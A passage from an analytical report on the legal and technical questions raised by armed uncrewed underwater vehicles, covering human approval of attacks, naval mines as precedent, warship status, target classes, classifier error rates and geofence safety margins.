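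Ma and colleagues give arguments both for and against authorizing an attack before launch. They say that a UUV attack depends on surprise and that the vehicle must decide quickly from limited observations. But they expect a UUV to attack deliberately because it has no crew to protect. A vehicle with time to prepare might also have time to request permission, if its target does not leave first.

### Minelaying, tracking and torpedo attack

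Keeping a person involved is easiest when the vehicle is laying mines. The chosen patch of seabed does not move, so a UUV could surface some distance away to get final permission and lose a few hours at most. The main tactical objection is that surfacing might alert the enemy to the minefield. A navy can easily have a person decide whether to release the mines, but not whether they later attack each passing ship, because a mine on the seabed cannot surface to get permission.

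Tracking a submarine requires no authority to attack. A UUV that follows the wrong submarine wastes time and might cause an incident, but it does not sink anything. It can report at intervals, though each trip to the surface risks losing the submarine. Landreth and Pfau would have a person supervise tracking, with the vehicle prompting that person when it needs direction. The distinction between tracking and attacking matters less if the vehicle carries torpedoes, because it may already be in a good position to fire. A navy could still let it follow a target without permission but require permission to fire.

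Human approval is hardest to preserve in torpedo attacks on moving ships, because a short delay can lose the target. Such attacks are also becoming more practical for large UUVs. Allison (2026) reported in *British drone submarine fires torpedo off Scotland* that the Royal Navy's 12-metre Excalibur launched an American Mk 48 torpedo on 13 September 2026. Britain said that neither it nor the United States had previously fired a heavyweight torpedo from an uncrewed undersea vehicle. The trial used an exercise torpedo and focused on integrating the weapon with the vehicle, so it is not evidence that either navy would let the vehicle choose a target.

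The need to delegate authority also varies from one torpedo attack to another. A warship at anchor may still be there after the next scheduled contact, and a UUV may be able to follow a slow submarine until its operators reply. A destroyer passing at 15 knots leaves much less time to request permission, especially if the UUV cannot surface safely.

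## Naval mines and torpedoes as precedents

Navies have used weapons that attack without a person's decision for well over a century. Nobody decides to sink the particular ship that hits a moored mine, and a torpedo may finish its run with no one guiding it. States regulate both weapons but have banned neither. A navy could therefore argue that a UUV with a list of permitted targets is only a more selective mine.

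### How mines and torpedoes find a target

Some early mines, known as controlled mines, had an operator ashore who watched the minefield and fired a mine through an electric cable when an enemy ship came near. A contact mine contains its whole firing circuit and explodes when any ship triggers it. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Naval Mining and Naval Mines* (1925) noted that controlled mines did not endanger friendly ships but were purely defensive, while contact mines threatened both sides equally. A navy could hardly run a cable from mines outside an enemy port back to an operator, so it had to mine those waters without one, much as a navy might today with a distant UUV.

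A moored contact mine floats below the surface on a cable attached to an anchor. People choose where to lay it and how deep it floats, which affects how large a ship must be to hit it. Once laid, it explodes when any hull hits it.

An influence mine can explode without contact. Its sensors measure a passing ship's magnetic field, noise or effect on water pressure, and the mine fires when the readings match its settings. Many of these mines lie on the seabed, where they normally work only in water shallower than 200 metres, according to the think tank Chatham House. *Evolving Legalities of Post-Conflict Mine Clearance*, a 2026 analysis from India's National Maritime Foundation, reports that modern influence mines can detect the signatures of particular classes of vessel and sometimes of specific ships.

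A crew usually detects a ship and judges what it is before firing a homing torpedo towards it. The torpedo then follows the ship's noise or the echoes of its own sonar. It may follow the wrong ship if another is closer or louder, but its run lasts only minutes.

The US Navy has already used weapons that recognise a target by its sound and attack it without human approval. One was CAPTOR, short for "encapsulated torpedo", which combined a mine with a torpedo. The capsule was moored in deep water, where its sensors listened for submarines. When they detected a hostile submarine's acoustic signature, the capsule released the torpedo to attack it. Nasu and Letts (2020), in *The Legal Characterization of Lethal Autonomous Maritime Systems*, cite CAPTOR as an example of how technology has blurred the legal line between torpedoes and mines. Their other example is the Submarine Launched Mobile Mine,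 which drives itself to a chosen spot and waits for a specified surface target.

### What the law requires

Both sides in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 laid contact mines so freely that states agreed on Hague Convention VIII in 1907 to protect merchant shipping. The text, published by the U.S. State Department, prohibits:

- unanchored contact mines, unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them
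- anchored contact mines that stay dangerous after breaking loose
- torpedoes that stay dangerous after missing their target

The 1907 Hague Convention VIII prohibits laying contact mines off an enemy's coast "with the sole object of intercepting commercial shipping". This rule is weak because a navy can nearly always claim another purpose, but France and Germany still entered reservations to it.

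A state that uses anchored mines must take every possible precaution to protect peaceful shipping. War on the Rocks notes that this category is broader than commercial shipping. The state must do its utmost to make the mines harmless within a limited time. If it stops watching them, it must announce the danger zones "as soon as military exigencies permit". After the war, it must do its utmost to remove the mines.

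The *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (1994), drafted by legal and naval experts, applies similar duties to mines of all kinds. It does not bind states, but many lawyers treat it as a guide to customary law. Under its rules, a navy must record where it lays mines, keep them out of neutral waters and provide safe alternative routes for neutral ships. A mine must neutralise itself if it breaks loose or the navy otherwise loses control of it. The navy must also announce that it has laid armed mines, unless they "can only detonate against vessels which are military objectives".

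That exception allows a navy to keep a minefield secret if its mines are selective enough. China's official description of the 2025 parade formation mentioned covert minelaying for blockade. The manual would permit this with such mines, although the blockade itself would need a public declaration. But the "can only" wording is strict, and a mine that usually ignores ferries does not meet it.

In these rules, "control" must mean something close to a mine staying where its users put it and working as they set it. If it required a working link to an operator, a contact mine would be out of control as soon as the ship that laid it sailed away, and the manual would in effect ban nearly all mines. A UUV following its program inside its assigned area might also be under control by this standard. China's 2022 requirement that people be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time is much stricter,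 and no contact mine could meet it.

*The Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare*, published by the US Naval War College, focuses more on new technology. Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg, who co-wrote it, compares the two manuals in the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein*. The Newport Manual treats mines as a *method* of warfare when a navy uses them to keep ships out of an area, and as a *means* of warfare when it designs or uses them to attack a specific target. A UUV waiting to torpedo a destroyer seems closer to a means.

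The Newport Manual is weak evidence of what China accepts. Its authors include Americans, Australians and Japanese but nobody from a Chinese institution. One of them, James Kraska, writes in the Lieber Institute's *A Map to the Second Edition of the Newport Manual* (2025) that the manual is meant to synchronise legal policy among the US Navy and its allies.

The 2026 war between the United States and Iran showed why a navy needs to know where its mines are. Just Security's *Mined and Blockaded* reports that, according to US officials, Iranian boats laid mines in the Strait of Hormuz. The crews apparently worked in the dark without mapping the mines, and some mines drifted. If so, Iran could neither direct ships safely around them nor clear them quickly. The National Maritime Foundation points out that a state that loses track of its mines still has a duty to clear them but may be unable to.

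### Whether the 1907 convention binds China

China appears to be a party to the convention, but it would apply in few wars. The entry for the *Convention relative to the laying of automatic submarine contact mines* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty register, shows that China joined in 1917 and lists no reservation or withdrawal. The People's Republic was founded 32 years later, and the register contains no later statement from Beijing about the accession.

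Article 7 limits the convention more severely, because the rules apply only if every state in the war is a party. The United States and Japan are parties, so the convention could apply to a war between them and China. The register does not list Russia, the Philippines or South Korea as parties, so the convention would stop applying if any of them joined. Haines (2014), in *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, finds that the convention has never strictly applied in any war since 1907. The convention also covers only automatic contact mines, not modern influence mines.

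China still has duties under customary law, which develops from what states generally do and accept as law. Haines concludes that the convention influenced customary law on sea mines, and Nasu and Letts find that states now apply its basic restrictions to naval mines in general. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had violated customary law by mining Nicaraguan harbours without giving notice. China could not avoid that duty by citing Article 7, although the content of a customary rule is often easier to dispute than a treaty's text.

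### The argument from precedent

The argument for treating an armed UUV like a mine has four steps:

1. Naval mines are lawful if their users follow the rules.
2. A mine attacks a ship without a person choosing that ship.
3. The law therefore does not require a person to approve every attack at sea.
4. A UUV whose targets, area and mission time people have limited in advance is no worse than a mine.

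If all four are true, a navy may lawfully let such a UUV attack while it is out of contact.

The first step is true, but the states that wrote the 1907 convention hardly endorsed mines. The preamble says that circumstances made it "impossible to forbid" contact mines and presents the rules as provisional until states could agree on better ones. A navy that relies on the precedent should also accept the duties that come with it, including giving notice, keeping records and making lost weapons harmless.

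The second step is true of contact and influence mines, although people choose where to lay the mines and therefore which traffic they endanger. The third step follows from the first two. It refutes any claim that the law has always required human approval at the moment of attack, but it doesn't show that a UUV meets China's stricter policy.

The United States wants contact mines left out of the LAWS talks because they do not identify targets. A government that takes this position cannot easily use them as a model for weapons that do identify targets. CAPTOR is a better example because it recognised submarines by sound.

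The fourth step is the most doubtful, because a UUV on patrol differs from a mine in several ways.

### Where a UUV differs from a mine

| Weapon | Movement before attack | What it attacks | What its users know about its position | How long it stays dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moored contact mine | None, unless it breaks loose | Any hull that hits it | The place where they laid it | Possibly years |
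| Influence mine on the seabed | None | Ships that match its settings | The place where they laid it | Until its battery or a timer runs out |
| CAPTOR | None until it releases its torpedo | Submarines that match its settings | The place where they laid it | Until its battery or a timer runs out |
| Homing torpedo | Runs towards a target that a crew usually chose | Whatever its seeker follows | The firing point and course | Minutes |
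| UUV with delegated authority | May search hundreds of kilometres | Contacts that its software matches to a target class | The planned route or area | Days or weeks |

**Mobility** is the clearest difference. A mine waits for ships to come to it, so mariners who know where it is can go around it, and a cleared channel stays clear until someone lays more mines. A UUV can enter a channel after it has been cleared. If its sonar can recognise ships up to 5 km away, it covers about 79 square kilometres while stationary and about 2,300 over a day of travelling in a straight line at 5 knots. A programmed boundary could confine the search, but any warning to shipping would still have to cover the whole enclosed area.

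A UUV may be better at choosing targets than a contact mine, which will sink a hospital ship as readily as a destroyer, because software that classifies ships can hold fire. The law of naval warfare also suits this kind of classification because, as McLaughlin (2025) explains in *Some current (and enduring) challenges*, its targeting rules are mainly about platforms such as ships. This is a good argument against accepting contact mines while rejecting every UUV that attacks without approval.

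The reply is weaker if the comparison is with CAPTOR or a modern influence mine, since those can be selective too. A UUV's mobility can also offset its better target recognition, because it may encounter more ships. If its software mistakes one merchant ship in 100 for a warship and it comes within range of 300 merchant ships, it will make three mistaken attacks on average, provided it has enough torpedoes, whereas a contact mine can explode only once. Recognising a ship's type also does not settle whether an attack is lawful, because the San Remo Manual protects vessels that have surrendered, and a UUV cannot detect a surrender from propeller noise.

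A UUV's position is harder to record than a mine's. A navy can write down a mine's coordinates, but it may know only the planned route of a vehicle on patrol, and underwater navigation errors build up between satellite fixes. If the vehicle fails to return, the navy may not know whether it has sunk, is adrift with live torpedoes or is still searching for targets. The rule on spent torpedoes is also hard to apply. Nasu and Letts note that a weapon that steers itself might turn around and try again, so it is unclear when it has missed its target or completed its run.

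A UUV usually poses a danger for less time than a mine. Mines have remained dangerous long after the wars in which navies laid them, while a UUV on patrol drains its battery in days or weeks. A UUV that rests on the seabed could last much longer, though, and even a short patrol is much longer than a torpedo's run.

Mines and torpedoes are each a precedent for part of what an armed UUV does. Mines attack without anyone's approval and torpedoes pursue a target, but neither searches a large area for days before selecting a ship. CAPTOR comes closest, but it stayed in one place until it released its torpedo. The argument from precedent is therefore fairly strong for a UUV that waits at a recorded location and attacks only warships, and much weaker for one that roams.

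### A vehicle that only lays mines

The AJX002 is probably a minelaying UUV, and a vehicle of that type may never choose a ship to attack. Whether the autonomous weapon is the vehicle, the mine or the two together depends on the kind of mine and on who decides where to release it.

If an uncrewed vehicle carries contact mines to coordinates that an officer has programmed, the vehicle does not select a target and the mines do not identify one, so neither fits the UN expert group's 2026 description of a LAWS well. A mine like CAPTOR arguably fits that description on its own, whether an uncrewed vehicle or a crewed ship lays it.

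The vehicle and mine are best treated as a pair when the vehicle's software chooses where to release the mine. If the software listens for traffic and releases contact mines where it hears the most ships, it has in effect chosen which ships are in danger, even though the mines themselves are simple. Choosing the location is also one of the main precautions available to anyone using a contact mine. Lawyers could still dispute whether the vehicle and mine are "functionally integrated", as the UN group's description requires, once the mine has been released.

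Nasu and Letts observe that modern law regulates mines by how armed forces use them, not by the features of the device. That supports reviewing the vehicle and its mines together. Nasu and Letts are less certain that the law on mines extends to a vehicle with built-in explosives, which would matter if the AJX002 is itself a mine, as Covert Shores has suggested.

Treating the mine as the weapon would not exempt the vehicle from the law. The San Remo Manual prohibits warring parties from laying mines in neutral waters. The duty to record positions also means that the vehicle must report where it released the mines or bring the information home. If the enemy sinks it on the return journey, its users may not know whether it laid any mines. Having it surface and transmit the coordinates could reduce this problem, but might reveal the minefield.

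### Whether a UUV can be a warship

In an international war at sea, only warships have belligerent rights, which include attacking enemy forces, searching merchant ships and enforcing a blockade. The US Navy's 2022 legal handbook restates this rule, according to the Lieber Institute's *New Edition of The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations*.

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship as a ship that belongs to a state's armed forces, displays external marks of its nationality, and has a commissioned officer in command and a crew under military discipline. Schmitt and Goddard (2017), in *International law and the military use of unmanned maritime systems*, think uncrewed systems are unlikely to qualify as warships, though this doesn't necessarily make their use unlawful.

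Those who disagree rely on the history of the definition, which goes back to a 1907 convention on turning merchant ships into warships. Nasu and Letts find no evidence that the convention's drafters, who did not discuss uncrewed vessels, meant to exclude them. Heintschel von Heinegg argues that the definition was meant to prevent a return to privateering, in which governments authorised private crews to attack enemy ships. On this view, the definition requires military discipline but not people on board, and any state may designate an uncrewed vessel as a warship. But he also reports considerable opposition among the experts updating the San Remo Manual.

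According to Kraska, the second edition of the Newport Manual says that an autonomous vessel's commander and crew may serve ashore or on another ship. This reading is easier to accept for a remotely steered vessel. The Strategist's *How should the law treat underwater maritime autonomous vehicles?* says such a vessel is at least arguably a warship, but that the commander and crew requirements are problematic for a fully autonomous one. External marks are another difficulty for an undersea vehicle, as CIMSEC notes, although a submerged submarine cannot usefully fly a flag either.

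A UUV that is not a warship might still be a weapon that a warship uses. Nasu and Letts, drawing on Schmitt and Goddard, say that the launching warship would have to keep sufficient control over it. An XLUUV that sails from a pier and spends days out of contact would have trouble meeting that condition. China's new motherships could serve as the launching warships if the navy commissions them as such, but their officers would still need sufficient control over the vehicles.

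The line between a vessel and a weapon may depend on whether the navy expects to get the vehicle back. Nasu and Letts suggest that a system will probably be classified as a torpedo if it is single-use, but not if it can be recovered and reused. The Newport Manual similarly treats Russia's and Ukraine's expendable, explosive-laden drone boats as weapons. By this test, a torpedo-armed UUV that returns to port looks more like a vessel, whether or not it legally qualifies as a warship.

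The classification also matters in peacetime, because warships have a right of innocent passage through another country's territorial sea, although some states demand notice or permission. Torpedoes and mines have no such right, and their presence without the coastal state's consent would violate its sovereignty. The Lowy Institute's *South China Sea's next legal frontier* suggests that China might insist its uncrewed vessels are lawful warships, while a weaker rival might accuse it of breaking the law of naval warfare.

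In 2016 the Chinese navy seized an American underwater glider in the South China Sea as a US government ship was recovering it. Nasu and Letts conclude that China had no right to take the glider, because it was US government property regardless of its legal category.

Designating a UUV as a warship would not mean that a person controls its attacks. In Kraska's account of the Newport text, an officer may command a vessel that "operates independently of human decision-making". The officer could therefore command a submerged UUV for days without knowing which ship it was about to attack.

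## Target classes approved in advance

A commander who will be out of contact when a UUV meets a ship can still decide beforehand what kind of ship it may attack. The vehicle stores a description of that kind of ship, and its software compares the description with sensor data. This description is usually called a target profile. *Target profiles* (2020), a briefing paper by the campaign group Article 36, defines the term as "the set of conditions under which such a system will apply force".

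### Matching a contact to a class

A ship's engines and propellers give off a pattern of tones that depends on how fast the shafts turn and how many blades the propellers have. Engineers can train software on recordings of known ships to score each new contact by how closely it resembles the approved class. The commander might add conditions, such as a minimum size, a range of speeds, or frequent changes of course, which merchant ships usually avoid because turning wastes fuel. Each added condition rules out some intended targets as well as some ships that the commander wants to spare. For example, a destroyer drifting with its engines almost stopped would fail a test based on speed.

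The vehicle attacks only if the score passes a threshold that people set before launch. A higher threshold reduces attacks on the wrong ships but lets more enemy warships go. No setting avoids both errors if some merchant ships score as highly as some warships. A commander who approves a class without knowing the threshold has therefore only vaguely specified which ships the vehicle may attack.

### One ship, one formation or any ship of a type

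The narrowest permission covers one identified ship. People can establish that it is an enemy warship before the vehicle sails, so the software only has to find it again. This is hard to do by sound. *Open-Set Vessel Re-Identification from Underwater Ship-Radiated Noise* (Tyagi, 2026) tested whether software could recognise 40 individual ships from recordings of different passages. Two methods each ranked the right ship first about a quarter of the time, and combining them raised this to 35%. These rates are far better than chance, but Tyagi concludes that the results support giving a human analyst a shortlist, not identifying a ship.

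Attacking a destroyer's sister ship by mistake would be less serious than attacking a ferry by mistake. The vehicle would have exceeded its orders, but the sister ship would normally be a lawful target too.

When a commander permits an attack on a specific formation, the software has more information for identifying the target, because it can look for several ships moving together. But warships often sail with supply ships and pass through merchant traffic. The commander has to specify whether the permission covers the whole group or only certain ships in it, and whether it still covers a ship that leaves.

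The broadest permission lets the vehicle attack any ship of an approved type. People choose the type, and the software then finds a matching ship, which might not even have been in service when the vehicle sailed. Under the UN group chair's reading, this permission makes the vehicle a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS).

The choice between these permissions affects who carries out the duty to verify the target. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026) divides this duty into gathering information, assessing its reliability, classifying the target legally, and identifying the particular object to be attacked. An operator who has preselected a ship must verify it before launching the attack. Sari argues that if the operator has approved only a category, nobody can complete the verification at launch, because the duty concerns the actual object and nobody knows yet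 which one it will be.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) holds instead that people must assess the lawfulness of all possible strikes before they activate the weapon, taking account of foreseeable changes over the whole area and period in which it is active. That demands a lot of someone launching a week-long patrol. Sari's account describes such a patrol more realistically, but it means that some of the checking has to happen at sea. When a UUV is out of contact, only its software can do that checking, so the software's error rate becomes part of the legal question.

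### Why a good classifier can be wrong half the time

Suppose a navy's UUVs detect 10,000 contacts over many patrols, and 2% of them, or 200, are valid targets. The software correctly flags 95% of the valid targets, or 190, and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,800 contacts, or 196. Only 190 of the 386 flagged contacts, about 49%, are valid targets. The share is this low, despite the software's low error rate, because there are 49 times as many other contacts as valid targets.

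The table shows how the result changes. The stricter threshold is assumed to flag 80% of valid targets and 0.2% of other contacts.

| Conditions | Valid targets | Other contacts | Valid targets flagged | Others flagged | Flagged contacts that are valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 200 | 9,800 | 190 | 196 | 49% |
| Stricter threshold | 200 | 9,800 | 160 | 20 | 89% |
| 95% less other traffic | 200 | 490 | 190 | 10 | 95% |
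| Stricter threshold and less traffic | 200 | 490 | 160 | 1 | 99% |
| Valid targets ten times rarer | 20 | 9,980 | 19 | 200 | 9% |

The stricter threshold reduces false alarms by 90%, but the vehicles miss 40 valid targets instead of 10. Operating in emptier waters reduces false alarms even more, without making the vehicles miss more valid targets.

In the last row, the enemy has kept most of its warships in port. The software has not changed, but ten out of eleven flagged contacts are now the wrong ships. To judge the risk, a commander therefore needs both test results and an estimate of the traffic, which may be out of date by the time the vehicle arrives.

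Listening to each contact twice would probably not solve the problem, because the software's errors are probably not independent. If they were, requiring two flags in a row would cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.04%, and about 98% of the remaining flags would be correct. But *UniqueShip* (Hashemi, Stout and colleagues, 2026) found that the characteristics of individual ships predicted the software's mistakes far better than distance from the microphone did, so a ferry that sounds like a frigate now will probably still sound like one in ten minutes.

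### How well software recognises ships

Published scores for recognising ships by sound range from about 40% to over 99%, and much of the difference comes from how researchers set up the test. One of the highest comes from Harbin Engineering University, whose researchers ran the 2010 torpedo trial. In *From Human Speech to Ocean Signals*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) adapted a model trained on 300,000 hours of human speech. It identified the type of ship in over 99% of five-second clips from two public collections, one recorded off western Canada and the other off Spain.

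Huang and colleagues used 80% of the clips for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for the final test. They do not report keeping all the clips of each ship in the same set. If they did not, the software could have been trained on one clip of a tanker and tested on another clip of the same tanker, which would reward it for memorising individual ships.

Hashemi and colleagues at the American software company Kitware measured how much a model's score drops when it is tested on ships it was not trained on. On the same Canadian collection, their model scored 71% when ships could appear in both training and testing, and 59% when they could not. On a second collection, its score fell from 89% to 42%. They then built a larger collection, with 4,218 ships, and used different ships for training and testing. Their best model scored 66.5% at sorting those recordings into four civilian ship types and background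 noise.

Recognizing ships in a different sea is also hard. When Huang and colleagues trained models on the Canadian recordings and tested them on recordings of Spanish passenger ships, standard networks identified 53–70% correctly. The adapted speech model correctly identified 80% of short clips and 97% of full recordings (29 of 30). This is encouraging, but every recording in the test was of a passenger ship, so the test could not measure how often the model mistakes something else for one, which is the error rate that matters most in the calculation above.

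More training data helps, but slowly. *ONCship* (Cao, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes 4,521 hours of Canadian recordings assembled at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an. A model that learned from these and from general audio scored 62% on the four ship types in the older Canadian collection. Because that test involved training only a simple final layer, the score probably understates what full training could achieve. In a separate test, models identified the individual ship correctly just over 53% of the time. This is better than Tyagi's result, but the ships and procedure were different.

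Hashemi and colleagues found that doubling the number of distinct ships in training added about 2.5 percentage points to accuracy. If that trend held, raising accuracy from 66.5% to 95% would take more than 11 doublings, and there are not enough ships in the world for that. Any large improvement would have to come from better models or other sensors.

Computing power on the vehicle may be less of an obstacle. *Towards Deployable Underwater Vessel Classification* (2026) describes a compact network that outperformed one with about 71 times as many parameters on the Canadian collection.

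None of these tests closely resembles a war patrol. The Canadian recordings mostly come from fixed microphones, and the ship labels come from vessels that broadcast their identity by radio. Hashemi and colleagues used only recordings with a single vessel within 2 km. A UUV on patrol may be moving and making noise, with several ships in range. Its target may be quieter than a merchant ship, broadcast nothing, and use decoys or change speed to alter its sound. *Modulation Feature Enhancement with a Multi-Stage Attention Network* (2026) notes that real ship-noise collections contain far more examples of some ship types than others, which makes recognition worse. A navy has presumably recorded many more merchant ships than enemy destroyers.

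Navies, however, keep secret libraries of warship sounds. Their task may also be easier, because software that confuses cargo ships with tankers, which often have similar engines, might still distinguish both from a destroyer. The public scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the Chinese navy can recognise an American warship.

Even a navy with better data would find it difficult to prove that a classifier is good enough. In the original example, software that catches 95% of valid targets could wrongly flag only about one in 5,100 other contacts if 99% of its flags are to be correct. To be 95% confident that it met this standard, testers would need about 15,000 independent contacts without a single false alarm. Hashemi and colleagues' collection covers seven years and has fewer than a third that many ships.

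### What a target class leaves out

Software that correctly identifies a ship's type can still attack a ship that the law protects. The San Remo Manual, which the ICRC publishes online, exempts certain enemy vessels and aircraft from attack. Some exemptions depend on a ship's purpose or conduct, which its engine noise may not reveal.

A hospital ship is the clearest case. It is white, carries red crosses and flies its national flag, according to Military Times' *Does modern warfare necessitate armed hospital ships* (2024). A submerged microphone detects none of this, and a hospital ship converted from a tanker may still sound like a tanker. *Underwater acoustic identification of hospital ships* (2010) notes that the International Committee of the Red Cross reported to a conference in 1986 that protecting medical transports at sea depended largely on the technical means of identifying them.

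The technical annex to the First Additional Protocol, as amended in 1993, provides a partial remedy by allowing hospital ships to identify themselves to submarines with an underwater sound signal. A navy could program its UUVs to listen for that signal, though this would protect only ships that transmit it.

Human attackers make this mistake too, even when they can see the ship. British aircraft sank the German hospital ship Tübingen in the Adriatic one morning in November 1944, a case included in the ICRC's online casebook. Human approval therefore does not guarantee a hospital ship's safety, but it gives someone a chance to notice the red crosses.

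Surrender is harder to program for, because it changes a ship's status without changing its type. A crew might haul down the flag, stop the engines or take to the lifeboats. Sonar may detect only the stopped engines, and a warship lying in ambush stops its engines too. Even visible signs can be ambiguous. The ICRC notes that Belgium and France treat a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk.

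Rescuing survivors does not by itself make a warship immune from attack, but the shipwrecked people in the water and lifeboats are protected. A commander who knew about the rescue might decide to wait, but the vehicle would still have a slow or stationary target of an approved type.

A target class based on a ship's design may include ships from the wrong country. Former US Coast Guard cutters of the Hamilton class serve in the Philippine navy, but two others belong to Vietnam's coast guard. A Chinese UUV searching for the Philippine ships by their sound might attack a Vietnamese one, even if Vietnam were neutral.

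Approving a class of submarine in advance could also endanger China's own crews. China, Vietnam and India all operate Russian-built Kilo-class submarines. In a war with Vietnam, a target profile broad enough to cover every Kilo would also cover China's. The navy could load recordings of its own submarines into the vehicle so that it spares them, but this would probably be unreliable because individual ships are difficult to recognise. Friendly submarines could transmit a coded signal, but this could reveal their position to the enemy. A cautious navy might therefore allow its UUVs to attack surface ships by class but require approval for every attack on a submarine.

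Finally, a target's class does not indicate who is aboard. In April 2023 the Chinese destroyer Nanning evacuated civilians from Sudan. If China had been at war, the ship would have remained a military objective, and its engines would presumably have sounded the same with evacuees on deck. Proportionality requires weighing the evacuees' lives against the military value of sinking the ship, and a person can do that only if they know the evacuees are aboard.

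### The ICRC's proposal on objectives by nature

In August 2026 the ICRC proposed adding a sentence to the UN expert group's draft: "That the use of LAWS is restricted to military objectives by nature." Military objectives by nature are inherently military objects, such as warships. Earlier versions of the chair's text contained such a restriction, but the July draft did not. The ICRC wanted any future treaty to include the restriction.

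The restriction suits weapons that attack by class. Approving a class in advance is useful only if its members are still lawful targets when the weapon attacks. An enemy destroyer normally will be, but a requisitioned truck may have returned to civilian hands. Warships are also easier to define for a machine. The ICRC compares a weapon triggered by the sonar signature of a type of enemy submarine, which a merchant ship is less likely to set off, with one that looks for utility trucks taken over by soldiers, which might strike civilians fleeing in similar trucks.

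The sea can also be emptier than the land. UNIDIR's *Testing the Waters* reports that experts expected fully autonomous weapons to appear first in the relatively "uncluttered" maritime environment. In the calculation above, emptier waters reduced mistakes more than a stricter threshold did. But straits and port approaches, where an ambush is most useful, are often full of merchant ships. The same institute's *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026), a set of fictional cases, puts a contested chokepoint and a busy lane used by neutral ships in the same sea. Its rules of engagement for fighting on land require more than one source to confirm a target in cluttered surroundings. A submerged UUV that relies on sonar alone could not meet an equivalent rule at sea.

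The ICRC's restriction would also have military drawbacks. Chinese forces have practised moving troops and vehicles on civilian ferries, which would be lawful targets while carrying them in wartime. Because the ferries would be military objectives by use rather than by nature, the proposal would let an enemy attack them with a crewed submarine but not with an autonomous weapon. That might help China during an invasion of Taiwan, but its own UUVs could not attack its opponents' requisitioned merchant ships. Some government vessels would also be hard to classify. A Hamilton-class cutter in the Philippine navy is plainly a warship, but whether one in a coast guard is a military objective by nature may depend on its wartime duties.

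The proposal limits what a weapon may be used against but sets no acceptable error rate. Elsewhere, the draft required identification to be "adequately predictable and reliable" but gave no figure. A navy could list only warships as targets, send its UUVs into a crowded strait with the 49% classifier, and argue that it had respected the restriction. To dispute this, its opponents would have to rely on the general duties to verify targets and take precautions, and on test results that the navy would probably keep secret.

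## Limits on area and time

A navy can limit where and when a UUV may attack, even if it cannot rely on the vehicle's software to recognise every ferry. If the UUV may attack only in waters that merchant ships avoid, and only for a few hours, few merchant ships are at risk even if its classifier is poor. Unlike a limit on target class, these limits don't require the vehicle to recognise anything, though a limit on area requires it to know its position, which is difficult under water.

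### What a fence can restrict

A geofence is a set of coordinates in the vehicle's memory. Engineers can use it to restrict three things:

- **Travel:** the vehicle turns back when it reaches the boundary.
- **Arming:** the weapon stays locked unless the vehicle is inside the boundary.
- **Targets:** the vehicle may attack a ship only if the ship is inside the boundary.

Suppose a UUV's torpedo can run 10 km. With only a travel limit, the UUV could wait just inside the boundary and sink a ship nearly 10 km outside it. An arming limit would not prevent this, because it also depends on the UUV's position and not the ship's. A target limit would prevent it, but is the hardest to apply because the UUV must estimate the ship's position as well as its own, and a sonar that only listens measures a ship's direction much better than its distance.

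The ship may also leave the fenced area during the attack. A ship sailing at 15 knots moves about 3.7 km in the eight minutes a torpedo might take to arrive. A careful navy would check that the predicted point of impact is inside the fence, although the ship may turn when its crew hears the torpedo. Engineers could also program the torpedo to shut down at the boundary. But the torpedo would calculate its position from the UUV's estimated position at launch, so any error in that estimate would shift the torpedo's boundary too.

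### How position errors grow

A submerged UUV has no satellite positioning, so it has to estimate its position from its own motion. *AI-Aided Advancements in Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Navigation* (2026) describes the usual method, in which gyroscopes and accelerometers track turns and changes of speed, and a computer adds these up into a position. Small errors add up too, so the vehicle also carries a Doppler velocity log, which bounces sound off the seabed and calculates speed from the change in the echoes' pitch.

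The speed readings also contain errors. *Information-Aided DVL Calibration* (2026) lists misalignment between the instrument and the vehicle, constant biases, and scale errors, which make readings too high or too low by a fixed percentage. Operators traditionally correct for these while the vehicle is on the surface and can compare its readings with satellite positions.

Sullivan gives the UUV300 a range of 450 nautical miles (about 830 km) at 5 knots, a trip of 90 hours. If the navigation error is 0.1% of the distance travelled, a straight run of that length leaves the vehicle about 0.8 km from where its software places it. An error of 0.5% leaves it about 4 km away. CSSC claims a submerged range of 3,000 nautical miles for its largest uncrewed submarines, and over that distance the same rates give errors of about 6 and 28 km.

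Those two rates are illustrative, and recent research suggests errors can be larger. *DVL-DeepONet* (2026) assumes a scale error of 0.7% to imitate practical conditions. The speed instrument in *Analytical Covariance Propagation for DVL-Aided Loosely Coupled SINS Under Attitude Uncertainty* (2026) has a specified error of 1.15% of speed. *Learning-Based System Identification for DVL-Constrained AUV Localization* (2026) reports drift of 5–10% of distance travelled, or about 100 metres an hour, on missions of about 15 minutes.

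That last result is a poor guide to navigation error on a long patrol. Extrapolating the percentage to 830 km gives an error of 42–83 km, but extrapolating the hourly rate to 90 hours gives only 9 km. The vehicle in those trials travelled much more slowly than 5 knots, and a 15-minute test can't establish which of the two rates would hold for four days. A military vehicle may also carry better instruments. China has not published the navigation accuracy of its UUVs.

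Estimating position error from total distance traveled can also overstate it. A speed instrument that always reads 0.5% too high makes the vehicle overestimate its distance from its starting point by 0.5%, but this error shrinks as the vehicle returns. A UUV that circles in a small area accumulates less of this kind of error than one that travels in a straight line, although random errors keep growing.

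### The safety margin

To keep an attack inside a boundary, the software must use a smaller fence set back from it. A simple estimate of the margin adds three distances:

margin = error in the UUV's position + error in the target's distance + distance the target moves before impact

If the error in the target's distance is 1 km and the target moves 3.7 km, as in the eight-minute example, adding a position error of 4.2 km gives a margin of 8.9 km. The table applies this margin to a square 40 km on each side, after a straight run of 450 nautical miles.

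| Position error as a share of distance travelled | Position error | Margin | Share of the square where the UUV may attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8 km | 5.5 km | 52% |
| 0.5% | 4.2 km | 8.9 km | 31% |
| 0.7% | 5.8 km | 10.5 km | 22% |
| 1.15% | 9.6 km | 14.3 km | 8% |
| 5% | 42 km | 46 km | None |

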